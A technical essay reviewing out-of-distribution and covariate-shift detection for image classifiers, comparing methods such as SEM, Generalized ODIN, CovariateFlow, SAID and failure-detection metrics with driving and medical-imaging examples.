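Zhang and colleagues point out that flagged outputs normally go unused, so flagging every blurred or foggy image would waste whatever ability the model has to generalise. The image check that Dario and colleagues ran on foggy landing images had that effect.

Rejecting a shifted image loses a useful output only if the classifier would have labelled the image correctly. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky say that a benchmark shouldn't penalise a detector for rejecting a shifted image that the classifier would have got wrong. This objection applies to many of the shifted test images in DIGITS, which are 26,032 house numbers and 9,298 postal digits. At the accuracies given above for ordinary training, the network would label about 14,400 of them correctly and 20,900 wrongly. A detector that flagged them all would stop more wrong answers than right ones, but under the full-spectrum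 labels all 35,330 flags would count as mistakes.

With the better-trained network, the counts change to about 27,200 right and 8,200 wrong, so flagging everything seems a poor choice because it would discard far more correct answers than errors. These counts are rough because the accuracies come from networks with a smaller training set than the one in DIGITS. Even so, they show that the number of correct answers lost by abstaining depends on the model as well as on the image.

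Zhang and colleagues instead make the classifier responsible for labelling known classes accurately, while the OOD detector determines only whether the class is known. That division is reasonable if the system has another safeguard against wrong labels. Without one, nobody should count on the model to withhold an answer when the picture becomes unreadable. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three models that answer questions about images, blurring the pictures in steps until the outlines of objects were completely indistinguishable. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains, about half of the answers never changed at any level of blur, and over 90% of those answers still counted as correct. An answer can evidently be correct and stable without depending on the blurred detail.

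### From the premises to a label

The premises support accepting an image when people can still see what it shows and the model can still identify it correctly. The full-spectrum rule goes further and accepts any image of a known class, however severe the change in conditions, including the glare frame.

The broader rule makes practical sense for a benchmark, which needs a fixed label for every test image. An object's class stays the same whichever network a laboratory tests. If the label depended on accuracy, two laboratories with different networks would be scoring their detectors against different labels. This reason doesn't apply to a car, which uses only one model at a time and doesn't need labels that suit other models.

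### SEM, a score that subtracts style

Yang, Zhou and Liu also proposed a detector to meet their own standard. They wanted a score that responds to what an image shows and ignores how it looks. Their score, SEM, starts from the features x, the list of numbers that a network computes from an image in its last layers. They treat these features as a mixture of semantic information x_s (the content) and non-semantic information x_n (the style), and they assume that the two are independent:

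p(x) = p(x_s) × p(x_n)

Dividing by p(x_n) and taking logarithms leaves only the content:

SEM(x) = log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

A high SEM means that the content is familiar, so the detector flags images whose SEM is low.

Yang, Zhou and Liu estimate p(x_n) from the network's first layer, which produces filtered copies of the image called channels. They compute the mean and standard deviation of each channel over all positions, so a first layer with 64 channels gives 128 numbers. These numbers reflect brightness, contrast and colour but not where anything is, and earlier work on transferring artistic styles between pictures had found that they capture style well. Yang, Zhou and Liu then fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped curves, to the training images' style numbers to get p(x_n), and another to the images' last-layer features to get p(x).

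The next table applies the formula to the three frames from the camera, with invented values.

| Image | log p(x) | log p(x_n) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, clear weather | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Fog frame | −18 | −12 | −6 |
| Animal frame | −18 | −4 | −14 |
| Glare frame | −34 | −30 | −4 |

A detector that used log p(x) alone couldn't distinguish the fog frame from the animal frame. Subtracting the style term raises the foggy pedestrian's score to about that of the clear one and leaves the dog's far lower. The glare row shows a risk of this method, since the washed-out image gets the highest score in the table. An extremely unusual style makes the subtracted term very large, and because the two densities come from separate models, a modest error in either can outweigh the difference between them.

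Yang, Zhou and Liu also train the network further. They blend pairs of training images to make artificial OOD examples, then adjust the network so that the style numbers of real training images lie close together and those of the blends lie further away. This improves the estimate of style, so the subtraction removes more of it.

### Snow and snowploughs

The derivation assumes that content and style are independent, but on roads they often aren't. Snowploughs, for example, come out when it snows. When content and style are dependent, p(x) / p(x_n) equals p(x_s | x_n), the probability of that content given that style, rather than p(x_s).

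Suppose that 2% of training images show snow, 0.1% show a snowplough, and 90% of the snowploughs are in snow. Ploughs in snow make up 0.09% of the images, so the probability of a plough given snow is 0.09% / 2% = 0.045. Ploughs on a clear road make up 0.01%, so the probability of a plough given a clear road is 0.01% / 98%, or about 0.0001. The plough is about 440 times less probable on the clear road, so its SEM is lower by about 6, nearly as large as the gap between the pedestrian and the dog in the table. The detector might therefore flag it as a new kind of object, although "snowplough" was a training class.

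Cyclists are a more worrying case. If they appear in 5% of all images but only 0.5% of snowy ones, a cyclist in snow gets about a tenth of the probability of a cyclist in clear weather. A known road user then looks more anomalous because of the weather, which is the error SEM was meant to prevent.

Yang, Zhou and Liu acknowledge that separating semantic from non-semantic features is still an open problem. Zhang and colleagues describe features that correlate with the label without being meaningful as "pervasive" in natural images. Networks also rely on an object's setting. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested models on abstract shapes hidden in scenes. An ordinary ResNet-50, a common image classifier, named the shape in 8.71% of cases, while models other than their own named the background scene about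 60% of the time. Their best version, trained on images that began with an infant's poor acuity, contrast and colour and gradually improved, named the shape in 36.21% of cases and the scene in 20.07%. Training can partly separate content from setting, but the last-layer features of an ordinary network probably contain a good deal of both.

The first-layer numbers don't reflect only style either. A white lorry close to the camera can raise the average brightness much as fog does, and SEM would then subtract part of the lorry's signal.

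### DIGITS, OBJECTS and COVID

Yang, Zhou and Liu built three benchmarks, each with four groups of images. Near-OOD images contain new classes but resemble the training set or come from the same field, while far-OOD images differ in both content and appearance.

| Group | DIGITS | OBJECTS | COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ID | MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | CIFAR-10, 50,000 small photographs | 4,944 chest X-rays from one source, with and without COVID-19 |
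| Covariate-shifted ID | SVHN house numbers; USPS postal digits | CIFAR-10-C; ImageNet-10, other photographs of the same ten classes | 375 chest X-rays from two other sources |
| Near-OOD | letters; clothing | CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, photographs of other classes | 200 bone X-rays; 544 COVID CT images |
| Far-OOD | textures; photographs of objects and places | digits; clothing; textures; damaged CIFAR-100 photographs | digits; textures; photographs |

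They compared SEM with four existing scores. The next table includes two of these: MSP, the baseline, and MDS, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted, following Liang and colleagues' convention. All values are percentages.

| Benchmark and OOD group | AUROC: MSP | AUROC: MDS | AUROC: SEM | FPR95: MSP | FPR95: MDS | FPR95: SEM |
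|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS, near | 36.12 | 69.76 | 88.47 | 99.93 | 86.75 | 39.78 |
| DIGITS, far | 54.93 | 67.53 | 69.73 | 97.39 | 94.30 | 92.50 |
| OBJECTS, near | 71.55 | 72.50 | 75.73 | 88.83 | 86.87 | 86.77 |
| OBJECTS, far | 72.27 | 74.38 | 78.42 | 88.63 | 80.07 | 89.87 |
| COVID, near | 21.70 | 79.96 | 97.24 | 98.40 | 99.69 | 8.37 |
| COVID, far | 29.73 | 82.42 | 81.72 | 97.70 | 86.63 | 39.54 |

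On the classic version of DIGITS, which leaves out the house numbers and postal digits, MSP had a near-OOD AUROC of 96.06%. Adding them to the ID side reduced it to 36.12%, well below guessing. SEM went from 93.85% to 88.47%. (The printed averages for the classic test don't match the paper's own results for letters and clothing, which average 94.1% for MSP and 97.3% for SEM. The contrast is just as large either way.)

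MSP's AUROC falls so far because house numbers and postal digits make up 78% of the enlarged ID group. If the test pools all the images, an overall AUROC of 36% means that MSP's AUROC on the shifted digits alone is about 20%, so it scores a shifted digit as more anomalous than a letter or a piece of clothing about four times out of five.

Some of that suspicion is deserved, since an MNIST network probably mislabels most of the house numbers. But every digit label it gives to a shoe is also wrong, so MSP's ranking would be poor even if the goal were to flag wrong outputs.

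Yang, Zhou and Liu also ran the style term p(x_n) by itself on the classic MNIST test. Its AUROC was 99.78% for near-OOD and 99.96% for far-OOD images, higher than any complete detector's. A score based only on first-layer means and standard deviations, which carry hardly any information about which object is in the picture, can therefore solve the test almost perfectly. This may be the paper's most persuasive result, because it supports the complaint that detectors can score well on older benchmarks by detecting a change of style, whether or not one accepts that changed conditions should count as ID.

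The evidence for subtracting the style term is weaker. On full-spectrum DIGITS, the last-layer density p(x) alone had a near-OOD AUROC of 87.28%, and the subtraction raised it by only 1.2 points. It raised the far-OOD AUROC more, from 60.80% to 69.73%. So most of SEM's lead over MSP on letters and clothing comes from modelling the features directly and from the extra training. Without that training, SEM's near-OOD AUROC was 83.03%.

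### Where SEM does badly

On DIGITS far-OOD, SEM had an FPR95 of 92.50%, meaning it accepted more than nine in ten photographs and textures as digits. The other four scores had even higher rates. On OBJECTS far-OOD, SEM had the highest FPR95 of the five, at 89.87%, and it accepted 99.70% of MNIST digits as photographs of animals or vehicles. On COVID, its AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from chest X-rays was 52.50%, barely better than guessing.

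Yang, Zhou and Liu explain that style is often enough to recognise far-OOD images, and SEM is designed to discard it. On the classic DIGITS test, which has no shifted digits, SEM accepted 53.03% of far-OOD images at the usual threshold, against 6.45% for MSP. A detector of this kind could be a poor choice for catching a thermal camera connected to a model built for colour images, because the main sign of the mistake is the style that SEM removes.

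### What small pictures can show about weather and cameras

The OBJECTS benchmark comes closest to testing weather changes, because CIFAR-10-C includes artificial weather effects as well as blur, noise and digital defects. SEM's near-OOD lead is also smallest on OBJECTS, at about three points of AUROC over MDS, and SEM accepts 87% of the near-OOD images. Yang, Zhou and Liu give one result for the whole ID group, so a reader can't tell whether SEM treats fog differently from sensor noise, even though accuracy under the two can differ by more than 30 points.

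CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 pixels square and usually show a single object. Fog on a road hides distant objects more than near ones, but SEM averages its style numbers over the whole picture. Applying the score to a driving camera would probably require separate style estimates for different parts of the image, which these benchmarks don't test. Researchers have since looked for methods that handle weather and still detect new objects in full driving scenes.

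DIGITS tests an extreme change of source. Going from handwriting on a plain background to photographs of house fronts changes the colours, the lettering and the surroundings, whereas a replacement camera might only alter the colour balance and sharpness. The result shows that a detector's ranking can collapse when the source changes, but it gives little indication of how large a change a car can tolerate.

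The shifted X-rays in the COVID benchmark come from other hospitals and machines, so it more closely resembles a change of camera. SEM's near-OOD results there are excellent, but the sample is small and uneven, and all 375 shifted X-rays are from positive cases. The benchmark can therefore measure whether a detector accepts images from a new machine, but not whether the model can still tell infected patients from healthy ones in those images. It also counts COVID CT images as OOD even though COVID-19 is a training class, which fits poorly with the rule that a known class stays ID when its appearance changes.

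## The case for flagging changed conditions

People who reject the full-spectrum rule argue that a change in conditions should itself raise a flag. Accuracy usually falls when conditions change, as it did for the photographed house numbers and the noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, and some images retain too little information to work out the label at all. Nobody can measure the drop in accuracy while the car is driving, but a detector can measure that the picture has changed.

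Hong and colleagues cite research in which measures of a model's uncertainty got worse under distribution shift, so a system that flags a foggy image only when the model's confidence drops may miss it. The model then gives wrong outputs with no sign of trouble. Ordinary changes can cause this. Hong and colleagues' examples include chest X-rays taken from front to back when the training images were taken from back to front, and pictures of children when the training patients were adults.

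### Generalized ODIN

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) labelled images of known classes as OOD if their appearance had changed, which they call "non-semantic shift". They ask how a model in use can avoid making a prediction for a new class, and how it can "reject a low confidence prediction" for a known class that looks different. They say a model generally can't tell the two situations apart, so they use a single variable, d, which is either d_in or d_out.

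Their detector starts from the observation that an ordinary classifier takes d_in for granted. Its probability for a label y is really a quotient:

p(y | d_in, x) = p(y, d_in | x) / p(d_in | x)

Suppose an image has a 0.1 chance of being in-distribution and a 0.09 chance of being in-distribution and showing a dog. The classifier then reports 0.09 / 0.1, or 90%, for "dog". Hsu and colleagues build a network that computes each class's raw output as a fraction, and they use the numerator alone as the score. They train the network only on in-distribution images. Its structure encourages the numerator and denominator to match the two probabilities but doesn't guarantee that they will.

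They tested the method on DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches, infographics and quick drawings of 345 classes. They trained the network on photographs of 173 of those classes. The table's last column gives the share of images the detector flags when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary photographs.

| Test images | Classes | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Hsu and colleagues | Flagged |
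|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | new | 75.1% | 69.8% | 14.0% |
| Sketches | known | 75.5% | 84.5% | 37.5% |
| Infographics | known | 79.6% | 89.0% | 45.4% |
| Quick drawings | known | 78.8% | 96.9% | 83.1% |
| Quick drawings | new | 80.5% | 97.4% | 86.6% |

The detector flagged a known class in a strange style far more often than a new class in a familiar style. Among the quick drawings, a new class raised AUROC by only half a point. If road images resemble this test, the detector would be more likely to flag the fog frame than the animal frame.

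All of these flags are successes under Hsu and colleagues' labels. They asked only about rejecting low-confidence predictions, but they labelled every sketch as OOD, including any that the classifier recognised with confidence.

### When the image no longer contains the answer

The fullest recent statement of the case comes from medical imaging, in an appendix to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), where Anthony, Liang and colleagues reply to the full-spectrum position. They argue that covariate shift can leave a task without a definite answer even when the set of possible labels stays the same. Something in the image may hide or distort the signs a diagnosis depends on, and the model will still return a label, perhaps with high confidence. They would flag such an image even when the label happens to be right, because "correctness by coincidence does not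 imply that the prediction is trustworthy".

This addresses the objection that a flag wastes a correct output, because little is lost if the output didn't depend on the object. Nobody should want a car to drive on outputs like those Zhou, Zhang and Wang's models produced for fully blurred pictures.

Anthony and colleagues describe a continuum from benign corruptions to artefacts that invalidate the task. They accept that there is no agreed boundary, so they state which images count as OOD for each benchmark. They chose real covariate shifts that hospital records don't reveal, such as an ink mark on the skin, rather than ones that records can identify, such as a new scanner. Similarly, a car's maintenance log would show a replacement camera but not mud on the lens.

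Their main experiments don't seem to reach the far end of that continuum. They trained a network to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in pictures without ink, rulers or colour charts, then treated pictures with ink or charts as OOD. The charts they kept all covered less than a tenth of the image. A dermatologist could presumably still judge most of these lesions. The network's accuracy still fell by 20 points with purple ink and 9 points with black. This is good evidence that a small change can reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence that the lesions could no longer be judged from the images.

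More training might repair failures of this sort. Anthony and colleagues separated roughly 11,300 images with ink or charts from 31,600 clean ones, so such marks are common in this collection. They argue that privacy and the way hospitals acquire images often make it impractical to collect examples of every artefact in advance. That seems right in general, though ink is a poor example.

### Red ink and black ink

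Anthony and colleagues mainly studied how well detectors find such changes. They evaluated 40 detection methods on 7 benchmarks, with 3,795 settings and 3 network architectures, and annotated artefacts by colour in 11,355 images. The paper's title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

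Detectors showed a similar pattern. The Mahalanobis score, the same kind of measure as MDS above, had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. Skin lesions are reddish, so the ink closer in colour to the lesions being classified was easier to detect. The next table compares artefacts in lesion-like colours with those in other colours.

| Artefact | Mahalanobis, lesion-like | Mahalanobis, other | MSP, lesion-like | MSP, other |
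|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | 77.0% | 63.6% | 69.8% | 68.7% |
| Colour charts | 96.7% | 95.4% | 57.5% | 55.4% |
| Charts recoloured by software | 96.1% | 93.8% | 61.7% | 55.3% |

The size of the headline gap is uncertain because only 22 images had red ink alone, compared with 839 with black. In the larger sample from the charts, the Mahalanobis gap is between one and three points. The direction is more certain, because across the two real skin benchmarks AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for methods that use a network's internal features and 1.5 points for those that use its output or last features.

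An experiment with chest X-rays provides better evidence of the cause. The network identified enlarged hearts, which are bright in an X-ray, and the detector found small bright squares more easily than dark ones. When Anthony and colleagues darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the detector found dark squares more easily.

They attribute the effect to how the Mahalanobis score scales distance. It divides a deviation by the usual spread of the training features in that direction, then squares the result. To use invented numbers, a deviation of 6 adds (6 / 4)², or 2.25, where the spread is 4, while a deviation of 3 adds 9 where the spread is 1. Colour differences tend to lie in directions where the training features vary a lot, so a large colour change can add little to the score. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several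 methods, but not all.

The AUROC values are also somewhat optimistic, because Anthony and colleagues report results for each artefact using the network layer and other settings that worked best on it. With some layers, the advantage of red ink disappeared. An engineer who doesn't know whether the next problem will be mud, frost or a cracked lens can't choose the settings that way. Even someone who wants every changed image flagged can't assume that an ordinary OOD detector will flag them all.

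### Detectors built to find the change

The survey by Yang and colleagues links covariate-shift detection to "sensory anomaly detection" and puts it in a separate branch from detecting new classes. Several groups have built detectors for covariate shift.

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, wanted a detector that doesn't depend on any particular classifier. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, had proposed flagging the images that the deployed model gets wrong. Viviers and colleagues object that each model would then reject different images. Their detector, CovariateFlow, examines fine detail, where noise and blur leave traces. It blurs the image slightly to get the coarse content, x_L, and subtracts that from the original to get the detail, x_H. A normalising flow, a network of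 reversible steps that can compute exact probabilities, then estimates how probable the detail is given the coarse content, log p(x_H | x_L).

A low probability ought to signal a changed image, but blurred pictures often come out as more probable than sharp ones. On ImageNet200-C, a set of artificially damaged photographs, the probability alone gave an AUROC of 25.5%, much worse than guessing. Viviers and colleagues therefore measure how far the value lies from its average on training images, in either direction. They do the same for the gradient, which is how strongly the log-probability responds to small changes in the pixels, and add the two distances:

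score = |log p − mean| / spread + |gradient size − mean| / spread

If a blurred image's log-probability is two spreads above the mean and its gradient is one and a half spreads below its own mean, the image scores 3.5, so the detector can flag it even though it looks "too probable". Combining the two measures works because probability alone detects noise well but misses blur and colour changes, while the gradient does the reverse. A rival method that reconstructs the image with a diffusion model worked well on noise and blur but poorly on colour changes.

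Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examine the classifier's internal values instead. Their method, SAID, uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's values as a long list in which only a few entries are active. In their vision transformer, the list has 2,048 entries, of which 128 or 384 can be active, depending on the layer. For each class and layer, SAID stores the average list over the training images. The classifier labels a new image as usual. SAID then compares the image's list at each layer with the stored average for that label, and flags the image if the mean similarity is too low.

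The best layer for detecting a change depends on the type of change. Damaged photographs from ImageNet-C stood out most in earlier layers, while paintings and other renditions of known classes, from ImageNet-R, stood out most in the last. Combining layers improved on the last layer alone for every dataset, and SAID had the best average of eight methods on covariate shift. SAID uses a single score for both covariate shift and new classes, so a flag doesn't show which one caused it. The pattern across layers might, which would help a planner that should slow down for fog but steer around a crate.

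Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, argue that detecting covariate shift is important in itself, because a gradual change in a sensor can be an early sign that predictions are becoming unreliable. They also give the limit on any such detector. With equal numbers of ordinary and shifted images, the lowest possible error rate is

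½ × (1 − D)

where D measures how far apart the two distributions are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If a replacement camera is so similar to the old one that D is 0.2, even a perfect detector misjudges 40% of single frames. Comparing thousands of frames at once could still reveal the difference, but that would suit a maintenance warning better than a decision to brake.

Gabetni and colleagues tested 14 out-of-distribution detectors, five anomaly detectors and three diffusion-based methods. The unsupervised methods, which learned without examples of the shift, did badly on "near" shifts, such as a second collection of photographs gathered in the same way as ImageNet. Supervised detectors, trained on labelled examples of ordinary and shifted images, averaged 89.8% on near shifts, but most of the unsupervised methods beat them on "far" shifts such as heavy corruption.

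Their own method, S-PUNA, falls between the two. It needs ordinary images plus an unlabelled pool in which some images are shifted. It ranks the pool by distance from the ordinary images, then starts an ordinary group with the nearest few and a shifted group with the farthest few. In each round it adds the images that most clearly belong to either group. It stops when a measure of variety in the shifted group falls, which they show can be a sign that ordinary images are being added to that group. A small classifier then learns to separate the groups.

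The table gives the AUROC of CovariateFlow and S-PUNA. "Weaker" and "stronger" mean the lowest and highest of five severity levels for CovariateFlow, and near and far shifts for S-PUNA. The two methods' test sets differ, so their rows aren't directly comparable.

| Detector and images | Weaker shift | Stronger shift |
|---|---|---|
| CovariateFlow, CIFAR-10-C | 65.9% | 81.7% |
| CovariateFlow, ImageNet200-C | 64.2% | 80.0% |
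| S-PUNA, ImageNet variants | 97.9% | 98.5% |
| S-PUNA, satellite images | 99.8% | 100.0% |

S-PUNA's near-shift result on ImageNet implies that D was at least 0.85 on average, so the unsupervised methods missed a difference that was detectable. But S-PUNA can't flag fog the first time a car drives in it, because someone must first collect a pool of images that includes fog. Its average AUROC on ImageNet also fell from 98.2% when half the images in the pool were shifted to 91.6% when only 5% were.

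### Does a detectable change predict errors?

All these scores measure whether a detector recognises a change. The argument for flagging also requires that the changes it recognises be the ones that cause errors.

The changes that are easiest to detect are often not the most harmful. Dario and colleagues' image check easily detected medium fog, which did little harm to their landing model. Black ink lowered the skin classifier's accuracy by nine points, yet Anthony and colleagues found that black artefacts were the hardest to detect. Across ink colours, they report a correlation of just 0.39 between the loss of accuracy and the Mahalanobis AUROC. That estimate is very rough because it compares only four colours, but it doesn't support the idea that detectors react most to the most harmful changes.

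A single score has the same problem. CovariateFlow's score rises with the severity of each type of damage, but at different rates. A threshold that catches moderate noise may miss severe blur, and the score doesn't indicate which of the two hurts the classifier more.

In SAID, damaged photographs formed separate clusters in layers 4 and 7 of the vision transformer but largely overlapped with ordinary ones in the final layer. Perhaps the network had discarded information about the damage by then because it didn't matter to the label. If so, a flag based on the earlier layers would report a problem that the model had already handled. Karmacharya and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They asked GPT-5.5 to describe what each active entry responds to and judge whether the description fitted the picture. Covariate-shifted images had more misfits than ordinary ones, and the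 difference was larger in later layers. However, the 200 shifted images included renditions as well as damaged photographs, so the result may not hold for damage alone.

Some changes are harmless because the task doesn't depend on them. Hong and colleagues cite an argument that a shift should count as out-of-distribution (OOD) only if it affects a factor of interest. A known object against a new background should be OOD for a model that names scenes but not for one that names objects. Snow on rooftops and snow on lane markings may move an image equally far from the training data, but only the snow on lane markings is likely to cause errors in a model that finds lanes.

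Even when conditions do raise the error rate, flagging them may not be worthwhile. Let e be the share of wrong outputs in some condition. If a monitor knows only the condition, flagging every image reduces the expected cost when

cost of a missed error / cost of a lost correct output > (1 − e) / e

In the landing test, e was 20.2% for unaltered images, 26.1% in medium fog and 60.5% under the strongest brightness, which gives limits of about 4.0, 2.8 and 0.65. A designer who considers a missed error five times as costly as a lost output should, by this rule, switch the model off even in clear conditions. One who puts the ratio at 2 should leave it on in the fog. Fog is a reason to flag only between 2.8 and 4.0, whereas strong brightness is a reason over a much wider range. (The reasoning is the same at lower error rates.)

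### Caution where the label may be lost

Defenders of flagging can accept all of this and still argue for a narrower rule, that the system should be cautious when a change might have removed information the task requires. Some changes are harmless, but a model can be just as confident when that information is missing as when it is present, so in a high-risk setting the doubt should count against using the output. Anthony and colleagues take a similar position. They want to flag inputs outside the model's reliable operating conditions, but leave open whether to flag mild changes.

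The reply's persuasiveness depends on what happens after the flag. Hong and colleagues want a medical model to be able to output "I don't know" and pass the case to a human expert. A radiologist can look at the scan again or order a new one. But a driver who gets control back in fog has a few seconds to react and the same poor view, and a function that keeps switching off will also annoy people.

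The narrower rule would accept the fog frame, where the pedestrian's outline is still clear, and flag the glare frame. It would also justify flagging a dense fog image for objects 200 metres away while trusting the same image for objects at 30 metres. But it needs a measure of how much of the object is still visible, preferably for each part of the image. CovariateFlow measures how unusual the fine detail is, SAID measures how much the image resembles others with the same predicted label, and S-PUNA measures how much it resembles a pool of shifted images. A high score from any of them could mean that the pedestrian is no longer visible, or only that the image looks different.

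## The case for flagging only what the model gets wrong

Fog does no harm to a perception system until it leads to a wrong output, and a wrong output can do as much harm in clear weather. Averly and Chao therefore want to leave the cause of a shift out of the labelling rule. Their rule uses only the deployed model's output f(x) and the correct label y:

accept x if f(x) = y; flag x if f(x) ≠ y

An image of a new class always deserves a flag, because none of the model's labels could be right. An image of a known class in changed conditions deserves one only if the model mislabels it. The same is true of ordinary test images, but the full-spectrum rule accepts them even when the model mislabels them.

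*TrustLoRA* (2025) similarly criticizes systems that learn to cope with changed conditions but can't reject an image, because their users "accept the widely existing misclassification blindly". According to *OODBench* (2026), OOD research as a whole has moved from detecting new classes towards detecting failures. That probably overstates the change, since researchers still publish detectors with full-spectrum labels.

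### The same images with different labels

Averly and Chao treat the two rival rules, accepting every shifted image and flagging every shifted image, as special cases of their own. The first would be right for a classifier that never misreads a known class, and the second for one that always does. To show that real classifiers lie in between, they tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and several versions of CLIP, which learned from more varied images. The table compares the ResNet-50 with the largest CLIP model. "Accepted" means the image passed an MSP threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures.

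| Images of known classes | ResNet-50 right | ResNet-50 accepted | CLIP right | CLIP accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, newer photographs | 72.4% | 93.9% | 75.8% | 94.6% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 65.7% | 59.6% | 87.4% |
| Paintings and other renditions | 36.2% | 71.6% | 87.7% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet-A, chosen because a classifier confidently misread them | 0.0% | 81.5% | 70.7% | 91.2% |

The ResNet-50 labelled only 24.1% of the sketches correctly, but MSP accepted 65.7% of them, so at least 63% of the accepted sketches had wrong labels. Flagging every sketch would have avoided those errors but also discarded the 24.1% that the model labelled correctly.

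Viviers and colleagues objected that whether an image should be flagged depends on the model, as the ImageNet-A row illustrates. A detector for the ResNet-50 should flag all of these images, while one for CLIP should accept 71% of them. Retraining a model also changes the labels. This dependence is useful in a car, because the detector monitors only one model and should flag fewer images as that model improves. Engineers can easily relabel the test images they already have by running the retrained model on them. But they have to check the threshold again, because one that caught the old model's errors may miss the new model's.

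Averly and Chao also report that errors on shifted images were easier to detect when the classifier was more accurate on them. This is partly because their metric, the F1 score, rises with the classifier's accuracy even if the detector rejects nothing. F1 combines the share of accepted images that were classified correctly with the share of correctly classified images that the detector accepts. A detector that accepts everything has an F1 of 2a / (1 + a), where a is the classifier's accuracy. For the renditions, that is 0.53 with the ResNet-50 and 0.93 with the large CLIP model. Their comparison of detection scores is more informative. MSP generally beat four newer scores at separating right from wrong outputs on known classes, although no score was consistently best for new classes.

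### Model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An input is within a model's scope if the model's answer matches that of Ω, an oracle that returns the correct answer for any input. Labels based on distribution can differ from model scope in two ways. The model may be right about an unfamiliar input, in which case flagging it reduces availability. It may also be wrong about a familiar input, in which case accepting it reduces safety.

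In one example, a network classified CIFAR-10 photographs at increasing brightness. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Nobody can say at which factor the pictures become out-of-distribution, so a tester has to choose a cutoff.

Suppose the tester chooses 3 and mixes 10,000 originals with 10,000 brightened copies. The network gets 630 originals and 4,480 copies wrong. A perfect OOD detector flags every copy and no original, so it catches 88% of the errors but discards 5,520 correct outputs. If the tester chooses 2, a perfect detector catches only 76% of the errors, and four in five of the outputs it flags are correct.

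Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector in 54 scenarios, which combined two network types with new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. Even when the OOD images all belonged to new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the scenarios. Six real detectors also ranked differently when scored on the network's errors instead of OOD labels.

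The exact percentages depend on the mix of images. Doubling the number of originals in the brightness example would double the errors the perfect detector misses. Failure-detection scores also depend on the mix. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) points out that an error-detection AUROC on a corruption benchmark reflects a fixed mix of corruption types and severities that a deployed camera won't encounter.

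### Counting silent failures

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, criticise OOD papers that promise to detect a classifier's failures but test whether a detector recognises outliers. They also describe a problem with using failures as labels. Some detection methods alter the classifier's training, which changes the errors it makes. If a method makes the classifier worse by adding errors that are easy to spot, the method's AUROC can rise.

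One recommended metric is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose four outputs, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. The error rates for accepting the first one, two, three or all four are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average about 0.15. If the wrong output were the least confident, the average would be about 0.06.

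AURC therefore improves with the classifier's accuracy as well as with the quality of the ranking. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) separates the two effects by subtracting the best AURC possible at the classifier's accuracy, which leaves about 0.08 in this example. The corrected figure is better for comparing detectors on different classifiers, but the original is more useful to an engineer who can change both the classifier and the detector.

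Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several research fields on ordinary images, corruptions, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and new classes. No method beat the softmax baseline across the whole range. OOD detection methods did best only on new classes very unlike the training data.

The choice of classifier often mattered more than the choice of score. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a conventional network had an AURC of about 8% to 10% with every score, while a vision transformer with plain MSP had an AURC of 1%. However, the transformer did worse on wildlife-camera photographs. MSP also needs careful arithmetic because, at ordinary 32-bit precision, many high probabilities round to exactly 1 and lose their order. This rounding reduced the transformer's AUROC for finding errors on CIFAR-10 from 94.9% to 85.9%.

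In a small test, *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) also found that the MSP baseline detected a CIFAR-10 network's errors better than a simple feature distance, with an AUROC of 92.3% compared with 82.2%. The test used one network and only clean images, so it can't show which score would do better in fog.

### Three threats to a runway finder

Dario and colleagues, including Guérin and Delmas, use failure detection as one of three layers. They divide threatening inputs into violations of the operational design domain (ODD), which come from conditions the system wasn't designed for; out-of-distribution inputs, which lie inside the ODD but differ from the training data; and in-distribution errors, where the input resembles the training data but lies outside the model's scope.

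They also sort monitors by what each one examines. ODD monitors examine the operating conditions, OOD monitors examine the image, and out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors examine the model's internal values or output. By this scheme, MSP and most other scores that researchers call OOD detectors are OMS monitors. Such a score can't show whether the image was unusual or the model misread an ordinary one.

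For the landing experiment, the ODD requires a fully visible, marked runway, clear daylight and an aircraft inside an approach cone. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and limits the aircraft's angles. Of the 12,212 synthetic training images, 64% were inside it, and Dario and colleagues discarded the rest. They trained a small version of the YOLOv5 object detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 79 different runways.

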